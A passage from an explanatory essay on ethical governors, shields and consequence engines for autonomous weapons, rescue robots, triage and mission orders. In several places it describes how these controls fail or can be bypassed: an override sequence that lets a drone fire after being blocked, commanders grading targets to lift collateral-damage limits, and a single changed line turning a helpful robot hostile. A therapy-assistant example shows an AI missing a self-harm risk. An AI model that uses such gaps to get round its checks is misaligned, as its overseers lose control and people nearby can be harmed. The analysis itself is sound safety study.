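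The table would have saved the people in the taxi at level 1 but would not have protected the people in the flats at level 5, even though civilian harm can be legally excessive however important the target is. The result depends on a number someone entered before the mission, and the developers describe the necessity of these targets as relatively low in one place and moderate in another. They call the values in the table purely hypothetical, and nothing in the simulation supports choosing them over any others.

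The wording of the constraints matters just as much. The cultural rule is described as a ban on attacking cultural property, but its logical condition forbids attacks on anything near such property. The hospital was also close to the convoy, but the rule protecting it ruled out only the release positions that would damage the building. If the programmers had given the hospital a condition like the cemetery's, the governor might have blocked the whole attack.

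With a condition of that kind, the drone watching six armed people beside a hospital would hold fire without having to work out whether they were guards or fighters. That is right if they are guards, but if they are spotters directing shells onto a town, the drone would still hold fire after the other side had ignored a warning, when an attack might be lawful. The drone also could not give the warning, because the procedure has no step for one. Dennis and Fisher observe that most of these systems only veto or rank actions that another program suggests. But they describe a later governor for health care that monitors conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, and steps in with a remark or a gesture when it detects signs of trouble such as raised voices.

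The two missions are evidence that the program applies its rules as intended. Dennis and Fisher note that the scenarios gave the governor the facts it needed from the start. Arkin and colleagues accept that, in most situations, the technology of the time could not identify targets as accurately as they assumed. If a target is misidentified, the governor will approve the wrong attack even if its rules are correct. No soldiers or pilots faced the same simulated missions, so the work does not test Arkin's hypothesis that robots could behave better than people.

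### Constraints inside the behaviours

The governor was meant to be one safeguard among several. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists three others: ethical constraints inside the robot's behaviours, a component that adapts after a harmful action, and a component that advises people of their responsibility.

The first of these is known as ethical behavioural control. A robot of the kind Arkin had in mind runs many small programs called behaviours at the same time, for example to avoid obstacles, follow a road or attack a target. Each behaviour responds to what the sensors detect, and a coordinating function weights the responses and merges them into one action:

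action = *C*(*G* × *B*(*S*))

Here *S* is what the sensors detect, *B* the behaviours' responses, *G* their weights and *C* the coordinating function. The governor checks the resulting action, while ethical behavioural control restricts each behaviour that can use force so that it produces only permitted responses in every situation the robot can recognise. A drone built this way would not propose attacking the hospital. With a governor as well, either layer might still prevent the attack if a programmer had made a mistake in the other.

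The final report describes prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor, but no separate prototype of this component. The simulated aircraft did not have it either, since its controller proposed attacking everyone it identified as an enemy.

### An adaptor that simulates guilt

The ethical adaptor responds to harm the other parts failed to prevent. After each attack, it compares the actual damage with the damage the governor predicted. If the difference is above a threshold, it adds points to a running total called guilt. Criticism from operators can also add points. As the total rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons in stages, starting with the most destructive. During the mission, the total can't fall unless an operator overrides it. Once the total reaches its maximum, the robot can still do jobs such as reconnaissance, but it can't fire again until people have reviewed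 what happened.

In the published example, the points for an attack are

*a* × (*c* + 50*e* + 25*b*)

where *c* is the number of civilians killed, and *e* and *b* measure how far civilian deaths and damage to buildings exceeded what the target's importance allowed. The factor *a* is 1 on a mission of low importance, 0.75 on one of medium importance and 0.5 on one of high importance. (Any casualty on the robot's own side takes the total straight to the maximum.)

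A simulated helicopter on a mission of medium importance attacks a target after predicting no civilian harm. Ground forces then report two dead civilians, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged building. The adaptor adds 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75 points, out of a maximum of 100, and disables the most destructive weapons. A second attack also kills more civilians than predicted, which raises the total to the maximum, and the adaptor disables the remaining weapons.

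With these weights, the score measures surprise more than harm. The two deaths contribute 1.5 points, and the rest comes from the harm being greater than allowed. An attack that killed 20 civilians, as predicted and within the limit, would add only 15. That makes some sense for detecting faults, because a bad prediction suggests that the next one may also be bad. But then the factor *a* is hard to justify, because the attack that killed two people would add only 38.5 points on a mission of high importance, although the prediction would have been just as wrong. Arkin and colleagues call the numbers arbitrary placeholders, so a real designer could change them.

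The design has other limits. The adaptor can react only to harm that somebody or something detects, and in the example ground forces found the dead civilians. It also keeps a separate total for each robot. If every drone in a fleet failed to recognise a red cross under snow, each would have to make its own mistakes before its adaptor stopped it. A shared total would ground the fleet sooner.

### An advisor that asks for a name

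The responsibility advisor asks a human operator to accept responsibility for a mission before it begins. Arkin and colleagues designed it partly to answer critics who say that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. The operator enters their name, military identity number and date of last training, then selects a mission that a commander has already approved. They read through its obligations one at a time, with news cases that illustrate them, and then read any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

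Operators can also override the governor, in either direction:

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Robot can fire |
| Fire | No | Robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Robot cannot fire |

The two kinds of override have different safeguards. One operator can stop an attack immediately. In Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, Arkin compares this to a big red button. To allow an attack that the governor has blocked, the operator must first read an explanation of each broken constraint and tick it off, and then two people must enter separate codes. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and his co-authors add that it might be wise to leave out this second override, so that the system could err only by not firing.

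If the table is programmed literally, the robot could fire after both the operator and the governor have blocked the attack. For example, an operator might override an attack that the governor has allowed, and then a bus might pull up beside the target, so the governor withdraws its permission too. This moves the robot from the fourth row of the table to the second, where it can fire. The requirement for two codes should prevent this, as long as the software treats "stop" and "allow" as different commands and not as one switch.

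To test the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user in two missions. One was the cemetery case, and the other came from a video in which an American helicopter crew shoots three people who are planting a bomb and is then told to kill the one still alive. The advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions both times. The experiment could not show whether real operators would read the warnings or act differently because of them, and the developers planned to study this next. A typed name identifies who accepted responsibility, but a person can type it without understanding the constraints.

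The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is unjust to hold operators responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they cannot predict. Arkin and colleagues reply that their ethical components use rules that people can inspect and that never change during a mission. This is a good answer for the rules, but it doesn't cover a classifier that learns to recognise targets from examples, and the rules depend on that classifier's output.

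### Whether a governor can restrain its owner

Matthias has also questioned whether a governor can restrain the user who owns it. In Arkin's design, the owner's side writes the rules of engagement, marks the areas where the robot may attack, sets the thresholds, grades the importance of each target and holds the override codes. A commander who graded every target 5 would remove the limit on collateral damage without using the override, which requires a second code and sends a message to a lawyer.

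One reply is that an army's interests can differ from those of its individual members. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin believes that armed forces have reasons to want their members to follow the law, including the risk of war crimes charges, damage to soldiers' morale and hostility from local people. An army could therefore use a governor to restrain its operators, much as a haulage company uses speed limiters to restrain its drivers. The two codes and the reports to outside authorities also make it harder for one officer to break the rules unnoticed.

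None of this would restrain a government that wanted to break the law, since its own programmers could remove the prohibitions and switch off the reports. Restraining it would require someone outside the government to control part of the software, which Arkin's design doesn't provide for. Matthias's objection is therefore strong if the governor is meant to restrain states, but much weaker if it is meant to restrain soldiers.

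Leaving out the override that allows an attack would strengthen the governor at both levels, and the idea might be popular. In the survey by Arkin's project, 59 per cent of respondents thought that an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it found unethical, and 66 per cent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. But Arkin reports that the typical respondent was a young, educated man from America or western Europe who liked robots, so these figures are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

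The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, has objected that claims about ethical robots are overstated. Arkin's vocabulary gives the objection some force. The final report calls the software an artificial "conscience", and the adaptor has "guilt". Arkin and colleagues also contend that a robot that strictly follows the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion", because the law already contains a good deal of it. But a robot can follow a merciful rule without any concern for the person it spares.

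In Arkin's defence, the technical papers contain many caveats: the robot does not feel guilt, the constraints are a proof of concept that does not capture everything a battlefield requires, and recognition is an assumption. Someone who reads only about a robot with a conscience would miss these caveats. "Rule checker" would have been a more accurate name for the governor.

### Shields for controllers that learn

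Arkin kept machine learning out of the ethical components, but many robots now have controllers that learn what to do. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties until it performs well. This produces a large set of numbers, which engineers can't read like a list of rules to find out what the robot will do. A run-time shield filters the learned controller's actions without changing the controller, much as a governor does.

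Shields usually enforce a specification written in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "never" and "until" (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, *Mechanical Conscience*, 2026). Suppose a rescue boat must never hit a swimmer and needs ten metres to stop. Intervening when the boat is five metres away would be too late, so the shield has to block any action that would make a collision unavoidable. To do this, it needs a model of how the boat and the swimmer can move. If the model leaves out the current, the shield may approve an action that leads to a collision.

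Shields began as a safety technique. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and Jahn, 2024) extends them to ethics with a "moral shield" that restricts a learning agent to actions that fit a set of reasons ranked by priority. When the agent acts wrongly, a moral judge gives feedback on that case, and the program revises the reasons.

### GRACE and the therapy assistant

The same group later developed this into GRACE, a governor that can contain almost any kind of AI agent. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides the governor into three modules. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, such as "protect the patient's data". A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, picks a specific action that serves its goal. A guard then checks whether that action belongs to a permissible type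 and blocks it if not. The guard does a similar job to Arkin's governor, and the researchers say that in some applications it may amount to a shield.

One example is an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with two reasons for acting, to follow the patient's wishes and to protect sensitive data, and the first takes priority. A patient writes that they are going to a park to hurt themselves. The moral module treats the patient's location as sensitive data, so the assistant keeps it private and does nothing. A human adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger. The module then adds a third reason, to report foreseeable harm, and ranks it above privacy.

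This is easy to follow and to correct, which is an advantage over retraining a language model, since retraining may not fix the problem. But it also means the system learned to report the danger only after failing to do so. In a live service, someone could die as a result of that failure, so advisers would have to go through such cases before anyone used the assistant.

In the next case, the patient also tells the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the danger now conflicts with following the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked one above the other. The moral module therefore permits both, and the decision-making module chooses between them, perhaps based on how real the risk is or how likely an intervention is to succeed. GRACE is meant to keep moral reasoning out of an opaque neural network, but here the network decides the hardest moral question in the example. A designer could avoid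 this by sending unranked conflicts to a person, if one could answer in time.

If the assistant decides to report the danger and proposes to call a number, the guard checks that it is an emergency number. Jahn and colleagues mention two small implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They have yet to measure how reliably the full system follows its constraints, how much it reduces an agent's performance or how well it takes advice from real people.

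### A score for risk and a tally of violations

Two other governors from 2026 come with numerical results. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, combine a small language model with a fixed rule for a robot arm. ("Neuro-symbolic" systems, which include GRACE, join neural networks to explicit rules.) The model reads a description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability that it is unethical. The governor then calculates

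risk = 0.6*p* + 0.2*u* + 0.2*v*

where *p* is that probability, *u* is the model's uncertainty and *v* is the variance of its two probabilities, for "acceptable" and "unacceptable". If the risk reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. The last two terms partly work against each other. When the model is certain, one probability is near 1 and the other near 0, so *v* is at its highest just when *u* is at its lowest.

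The researchers trained the model on a public collection of short descriptions of right and wrong actions. On descriptions it had not seen, it missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. Its overall accuracy was about 73 per cent. Its performance on new descriptions got worse as training continued, a sign that it was memorising the training examples.

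A governor that misses a third of unacceptable actions is too weak to rely on alone. The bigger problem is that it checks the description of the task and not the scene, so "Put the knife on the table" would get the same score whether or not a child's hand was there. More accurate language models could reduce the number of misses but would not fix this. The researchers intend the governor to work alongside ordinary safety sensors, and they tested it only on simulated tasks.

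Batzorig and colleagues start from another weakness of governors: they judge actions one at a time, but several robots can each make reasonable choices that together cause an accident. Their filter, called "mechanical conscience", changes each proposed action as little as possible while reducing a penalty for breaking norms. It also keeps a running total of violations over a whole course of action, called "mechanical guilt". Unlike Arkin's guilt, this total can include violations that have not yet hurt anyone.

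The researchers tested it on four simulated agents crossing a shared space to reach their own goals, over 200 runs:

| Filter | Share of time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Each agent's own norms | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Norms between pairs of agents added | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Norms for the whole group added | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Checking each agent separately achieved almost nothing, and nearly all the improvement came from norms about pairs of agents. Putting a separate governor on each drone in a swarm may therefore do little. However, the test was small, and the researchers leave a comparison with shields and ethical governors to later work.

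Their filter also treats norms as costs, so it can accept a violation if avoiding it would change the plan too much. Suppose a rescue boat's controller proposes 10 kilometres an hour in an area where the limit is 6. The filter picks the speed *s* with the lowest value of

(*s* − 10)² + *η* × (amount by which *s* exceeds 6)

where *η* is the strength of the correction. If *η* is 2, the boat slows only to 9. It keeps to the limit only if *η* is at least 8, and a faster proposal would need a higher value still. That flexibility suits norms such as keeping a comfortable distance from other boats. For a rule like the ban on entering an area where divers are working, a designer would do better to keep an absolute prohibition.

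## Predicting consequences and choosing whom to rescue

A governor can stop a rescue boat from hitting a swimmer, but it can't send the boat to rescue one, because it only checks actions the controller proposes. If the controller proposes staying on the patrol route while someone drowns a hundred metres away, no prohibition applies and the governor approves. Arkin's governor also has obligations, but they only help to permit an attack the controller has already proposed.

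A governor that only filters proposed actions suits a weapon, which can safely hold fire, better than a rescue boat, which has no safe default. A programmer could forbid the boat to do nothing while a person is in danger, but the governor would then block proposals until the controller happened to produce a useful one. To rescue people, a machine has to predict who will be harmed if it carries on, then search for an action that prevents that harm.

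### The consequence engine

The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a consequence engine to do this. The basic version, described in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, was still a kind of governor that only ruled out bad actions. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) added a rule that lets the predicted danger to a person determine what the robot does.

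Their example is a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine lists the robot's possible actions and simulates each one, using a model of the robot, the person and the hole. It then scores the danger to each of them, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a low-speed collision:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
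| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |

If *h*(*a*) is the danger to the person when the robot does *a*, the rule is:

- if *h*(*a*) is the same for every action, choose an action that is safe for the robot;
- otherwise, choose the action with the lowest *h*(*a*).

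Here the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person. A governor that banned collisions would have blocked the only action that helps. The engine simulates and scores standing still like any other action, giving it a 10.

The rule strictly ranks the person's safety above the robot's, so the robot would destroy itself to reduce the danger to a person from 4 to 3. That fits Arkin's point that a robot has no life to protect, but a rescue service with one boat might object, because it couldn't reach the next swimmer if that boat were wrecked.

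### One person in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on a small wheeled robot in an arena about two metres across, with a virtual hole and other robots standing in for people. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, each for ten seconds into the future.

On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its route, drove into the stand-in's path and made it swerve away. This worked in every run, although the researchers don't give the number of runs. The test was easier than a real rescue, because the stand-in moved in a roughly straight line, as the engine assumed it would, and was programmed to avoid obstacles. A real person might stop, run or step over the robot.

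The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at the same time, from equal distances, in 33 runs. The robot saved both stand-ins in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14, according to a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014). Winfield notes that the robot clearly had time to save one. In the failed runs, it started towards one stand-in, then turned towards the other, and lost so much time that it reached neither.

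The engine caused this by starting afresh every half second, with no record of its earlier choices. The stand-ins were in almost equal danger, so a tiny change in their measured positions could switch the choice from one to the other. Each simulation also assumed that the robot would keep to an action for ten seconds, when it might drop that action after half a second. Most of the successes depended on luck. In some runs, one stand-in started slightly earlier or closer, so the engine detected its danger first and the robot was already on its way when the engine detected the danger to the other.

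Starting afresh had an advantage too, since it let the engine correct its straight-line predictions as the stand-ins drifted. A remedy should keep the new measurements but stop them from reversing the choice for trivial reasons. There are several ways to do this:

- The robot can choose at random and then stick to its choice. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov gave fictional robots this remedy in *The Robots of Dawn*.
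- The robot can switch only if the other rescue has become better by a set margin. A boat would then ignore a small wave but turn round if the first swimmer grabbed a buoy.
- The engine can simulate whole plans, such as "go to the nearer person, then the other", and include the time lost in turning.
- The designers can rank the people in advance.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used the last idea in a formally verifiable version of the engine. This version keeps the actions that are best for whoever ranks first, then chooses among those for whoever ranks second, and so on. They ranked humans above robots but put both humans in the same class, so the ranking would not have settled this dilemma unless someone had also ranked one human above the other. In their simulation, one person sometimes fell in because the hole lay between that person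 and the robot. No ranking could help by then, but the robot might have saved the person if it had waited somewhere else.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-break because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom to save. That is a good reason not to let a programmer quietly rank children above adults, but a weaker reason to leave out tie-breaks altogether. The robot could have chosen a person at random and stuck to that choice, which would have favoured nobody and could have saved someone in most of the 14 failed runs.

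### Turning the machinery around

To help someone, a consequence engine has to predict what that person will do and know what would be good or bad for them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed how easily a programmer can put the same predictions to other uses. They based their experiment on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot plays the game, and a second robot knows the answer. If the player moves towards the wrong choice, the second robot waves its arms and points to the right one.

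According to Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots*, a single function *q* determines how the robot acts. If *H* is how good the predicted outcome is for the player and *R* is how good it is for the robot, the three versions are:

| Version | Value the robot maximises | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* = *H* | Corrects the player's mistakes |
| Competitive | *q* = *R* | Takes the prize itself |
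| Aggressive | *q* = −*H* | Tries to make the player lose |

Elektor's *The difference between a good robot and an evil robot* quotes Vanderelst and Winfield as saying that "altering a single line of code" makes the robot competitive. Its sensors, simulation and knowledge of what the player wants stay the same.

If the aggressive robot predicts that the player will choose wrongly, it does nothing, so a governor that checks only proposed actions would have nothing to block. Similarly, if its rule were reversed, the robot at the hole could stand still and let the person fall in, at no risk to itself.

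An ethical robot gives people who want a harmful one the difficult parts ready-made, in a machine that others already trust and allow near them. They could write their own program instead, and a shell game between two robots is very different from a battlefield. The change from ethical to harmful could also be an accident, since a misplaced minus sign would be enough. Anyone who adds this kind of reasoning to a robot should restrict who can edit the scoring function, record every change and test the robot again after each one. Keeping some prohibitions in a separate program that does not use the score would also help, although they would not make a hostile robot rescue anyone. Winfield at first thought that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed these risks, but in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) he was no longer sure.

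### A triage rule and its errors

Medics face the two-person dilemma often enough to have standard rules for it. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care when there are too many to treat at once. A common American rule for disasters is START, short for "simple triage and rapid treatment". FPnotebook, a medical reference site, gives the steps, and HHS's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, from the US health department, gives the coloured tags:

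1. A patient who can walk is "minor" (green).
2. If a patient is not breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. A patient who starts to breathe is "immediate" (red), and one who does not is "expectant" (black), meaning not expected to survive.
3. A patient who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is immediate.
4. A patient with no pulse at the wrist and slow blood return to the skin is immediate, and the rescuer controls any bleeding.
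5. A patient who can't follow simple commands is immediate.
6. Everyone else is "delayed" (yellow).

A programmer could encode this triage procedure in an afternoon if the machine could measure breathing and pulse. The procedure needs no simulation because it already reduces medical experience to a short list of signs. A machine would also never skip a step because someone was screaming.

But following the rule perfectly would not make the triage accurate. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a systematic review, describes a 2015 American study by Bhalla and colleagues of 100 injured patients. START set the priority too low for 33 per cent of them and too high for 12 per cent. It gave a red tag to only about 14 per cent of those who should have had one. According to *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage*, the accepted limits in routine practice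 are 5 per cent for priorities set too low and 35 per cent for priorities set too high.

In *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, two nurses sorted patients using a modified triage rule. They tagged every patient correctly except those who belonged in the red category, more than half of whom they tagged yellow. The patients they tagged wrongly had severe injuries that did not yet affect their pulse, breathing or consciousness. A robot that checked the same signs would probably make the same mistake. To do better, it would need more information, such as a scan for internal bleeding, or a better rule.

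### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Any triage rule has to trade missed emergencies against false alarms. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated this trade-off from medical skill. They asked language models how likely each patient in a set of written cases was to need emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. From the two sets of answers, they calculated how many times worse each model treated a missed emergency than a needless referral. As in the search for flood survivors, this ratio determines the threshold. If the ratio is *k*, the model should refer any patient whose probability of needing emergency care is above 1 / (1 + *k*).

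The researchers compared the models with physicians' judgements of the same cases. They also reanalysed an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service:

| System, with no stated priority | Emergencies caught | Needless referrals among other cases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | about 10% |
| The other model families | 94–100% | 12–28% |

The small model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health was good at ranking patients by risk. It caught roughly 50 per cent more emergencies, with no more needless referrals, when it was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference for avoiding referrals explained much of the problem with missed emergencies, although the service still did worse than it could have using the model's own probabilities.

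The agreement with physicians is less impressive than it looks from the percentages. The main comparison used 64 emergencies, but these were only four distinct emergencies, each in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex. The models also ranked patients well, though slightly less so, on a wider set that included cases where physicians were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department. Because the study treated the physicians' judgements as the correct answers, it could not show a model doing better than physicians.

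A rescue service should state *k* openly, because default priorities varied from model to model and changed with how much reasoning a model did before answering. If the service leaves *k* unstated, installing an update could change its triage policy. Stating *k* does not fully solve the problem, because some models moved only part of the way towards the priority they were given.

### Matching a trusted medic

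START doesn't specify which of two red patients a lone medic should treat first, or whether the medic should leave a patient to search for others. In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme called In the Moment to study such choices. Most AI development requires people to agree on the right answers, but DARPA (2022) wanted algorithms for cases where they disagree. It proposed to measure how closely an algorithm matched a trusted human decision-maker. DARPA (2023) described difficult decisions as ones where trusted people disagree, no correct answer exists, and time is short.

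The method first gives a medic a series of hard choices to reveal the medic's tendencies, called attributes. For example, a medic who cares most about the number of lives saved might treat several moderately injured patients before one who is critically injured. The algorithm then looks for the option that best fits the medic's profile of attributes. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a version in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the profile.

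*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example with two patients, a thief and a less seriously injured person who tried to stop the thief. An unadjusted language model treats the thief first, but when the researchers set it to give great weight to "moral desert", it treats the other person first. In Kitware's version, with invented numbers, a medic might score 0.8 for this attribute, while treating the thief rates 0.1 and treating the other person rates 0.9. The algorithm treats the other person because that rating is closer to the medic's score, at a distance of 0.1 rather than 0.7.

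The programme's early results were mixed. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) first tested 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, and found no significant link between how closely an algorithm matched a person and how much the person trusted it. After redesigning the scenarios, they found a link for the number of lives saved but not for patients' later quality of life. When they recalculated the scores with a new method, they found a link for both. This result needs repeating on new participants, because the researchers developed the method after seeing that the old one had failed.

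In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report a later, stronger test with 64 military medical staff. It covered four attributes: how far a medic favours patients who were not to blame for the situation, favours members of the medic's own unit, protects his or her own safety, and leaves patients to search for more. When participants had to choose between an algorithm matched to them and an unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time, which equals the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase. However, closeness of match was only weakly correlated with trust ratings (about 0.22), accounting for about 5 per cent of their variation.

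In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with DARPA's methods at two military sites. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the design but gives no figures. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system. Cohn and colleagues also concealed this. Concealment helps researchers separate what people think of the decisions from what they think of machines, but it doesn't show whether medics would delegate to a system they knew was AI.

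These experiments measure whether medics will delegate decisions, not whether more patients would survive if they did. Yamin and colleagues could score their models against physicians' judgements, but In the Moment deliberately uses cases with no agreed answer. A medic with poor priorities would presumably also prefer an algorithm that shared them. This matters more when people are less involved in the decisions. Kitware says the second phase aims for delegation with the human "off the loop". By contrast, *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a casualty-assessment system, developed for a separate DARPA competition, that is meant to support expert responders and not replace them.

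Some of the cases also have more definite answers than the programme's description suggests. Dstl asked whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. If the attacker is a wounded soldier with the worse injuries, the medic must therefore treat the attacker first, whatever the medic's profile. A designer could make this rule a constraint and use the profile only to choose among the remaining options, for example when two patients' injuries are equally urgent.

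The personal safety attribute should not carry over from medics to robots at all. A medic who stays behind a wall under fire is protecting their own life, but a robot that did the same would leave a casualty in the open to save a piece of equipment.

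## Writing ethical limits into mission orders

A commander can also make the moral decisions before a mission and write them into the machine's orders. Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee developed this approach at the US Naval Postgraduate School, mainly for unmanned boats, submarines and aircraft. The machine does no moral reasoning. People write orders whose limits they understand and can answer for, and the machine follows them even when nobody can reach it by radio. According to the school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, commanders should be able to trust that such systems "will do what they are told to do" and will not do what they are forbidden to do.

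A mission order sets out in advance every stage of the mission and what the machine must do after each one, whereas an ethical governor checks actions one at a time. Navies have long sent crewed submarines to sea with written orders because they can't supervise them continuously, and an unmanned submarine may be out of contact for just as long.

### Turning a mission into orders

Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, describe the method in a report funded by the arms manufacturer Raytheon. It works roughly like this:

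1. Planners divide the mission into phases, each with one goal, such as searching an area.
2. They attach constraints to single phases or to the whole mission.
3. For each phase, they specify what the machine does next after a success, a failure or an exception.
4. They write the orders in a language that people can read and that software can translate for different robots. Other software checks the orders for gaps and contradictions.
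5. They run the mission in simulation, correct the orders and repeat the checks until the commander can approve them.

An exception means the machine is about to break a constraint or has met a problem nobody planned for. Suppose an unmanned submarine has orders to search an area while staying 1,000 metres from any ship. The phase ends in failure if the submarine covers the whole area and finds nothing, and in an exception if a ferry comes towards it and it can't keep its distance. If success and failure were the only outcomes, the planners would have to treat meeting the ferry as a failed search, and the submarine might start on the next area instead of getting out of the way.

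The check for contradictions uses a formal vocabulary, or ontology, which defines terms such as "mission", "goal", "constraint" and "vehicle" and the rules that connect them. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and each outcome of a goal can lead to only one next goal. Software can then find a phase that nothing leads to, or an order to avoid ships given to a vehicle that cannot detect them. The check on what a vehicle can detect depends on what people have entered, so if someone records that a camera can recognise hospital ships, the software accepts this whether the camera is right 99 per cent of the time or 50 per cent.

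Brutzman and colleagues also want commanders to sign orders digitally and to keep a tamper-resistant record of every message. If an enemy captured a robot and used it to attack a neutral ship, the record could show that its commander had never approved the attack.

### Checking every path

The group's first robot submarine, Phoenix, had a more ambitious design. It went to sea in the mid-1990s with a separate computer that acted as captain, reasoning from rules and facts. Phoenix worked well in its sea trials, but the researchers realised that nobody could, in general, prove in advance that such a program would carry out a given mission correctly. Rules that each look sensible can conflict in a situation nobody anticipated.

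For Phoenix's successor, Aries, the researchers used a finite set of mission phases, with a fixed next phase for each outcome. If the phases never loop back, the mission has a limited number of paths, and people can check them all, as the researchers did for Aries's missions. This made Aries less flexible, since it could not work out a new plan from general principles, but the researchers could know what it would do.

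*An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012) describes a small example mission in which an unmanned submarine searches Area A, takes a sample there, searches Area B, meets another vehicle and returns to base. If the search of Area A fails, the submarine goes on to Area B without a sample, and if the sampling fails, it goes straight home. A person, playing the vehicle, tells the program whether each step succeeded. Three yes-or-no questions could have eight sequences of answers, but only six can occur, because a vehicle that fails to search Area A never tries to take a sample.

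When the researchers went through the paths, they questioned an order that sent the vehicle home if it failed to get a sample in Area A, even though it could try Area B. They concluded that only a higher authority could explain the order.

The researchers then added a question before each step about whether the vehicle could carry it out ethically. The person answered this too, because the researchers did not expect a robot to judge it as well as a person could. Eight questions could have 256 sequences of answers, but the researchers found only 19. They examined all 19 and agreed that the program applied the ethical constraints correctly.

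They seem to have missed a mistake. One constraint told the vehicle to go to the rendezvous if it could not search Area A ethically, but in the published log it goes to Area B. The number of paths points to the same mistake, as counting backwards from the end of the mission shows:

| Step | What can happen | Paths from here |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Unethical, so abort; arrives; does not arrive | 3 |
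| Rendezvous | Unethical, so abort; otherwise return to base | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Area B | Unethical, so abort; otherwise rendezvous | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Sample | Unethical, so abort; succeeds, so Area B; fails, so return to base | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| Area A | Unethical, so rendezvous; succeeds, so sample; fails, so Area B | 4 + 9 + 5 = 18 |

The orders as written have 18 paths. There would be 19 only if the vehicle went to Area B when it couldn't search Area A ethically, which would change the 4 in the last row to a 5. The published program sends the vehicle to the rendezvous instead, so the log probably came from a different version of the program.

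This is a small slip in a demonstration, but three experts had read and approved every path. People who check every path can still fail to compare each one properly with the orders. A program that compared them automatically would be safer, but in 2020 Brutzman and colleagues still listed automated testing of every path in every mission as future work.

Checking also gets harder as missions grow. Five phases with three outcomes each have at most 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but ten phases have up to 59,049. If a phase can repeat, the number of paths is unlimited unless the orders limit the number of repeats or the time.

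### A sailor, a lifeboat and pirates

Brutzman and McGhee (2019), in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, set out orders for a drone that helps when a sailor falls overboard:

| Phase | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Launch |
| 2 | Go straight to the sailor's best known position |
| 3 | Search for the sailor and mark the position |
| 4 | Track the sailor until safe, without interfering with the rescue |
| 5 | Go to the recovery point |
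| 6 | End in success: halt and prepare for recovery |
| 7 | End in failure: halt and deploy a recovery beacon |
| 8 | End in an exception: halt and await further orders |

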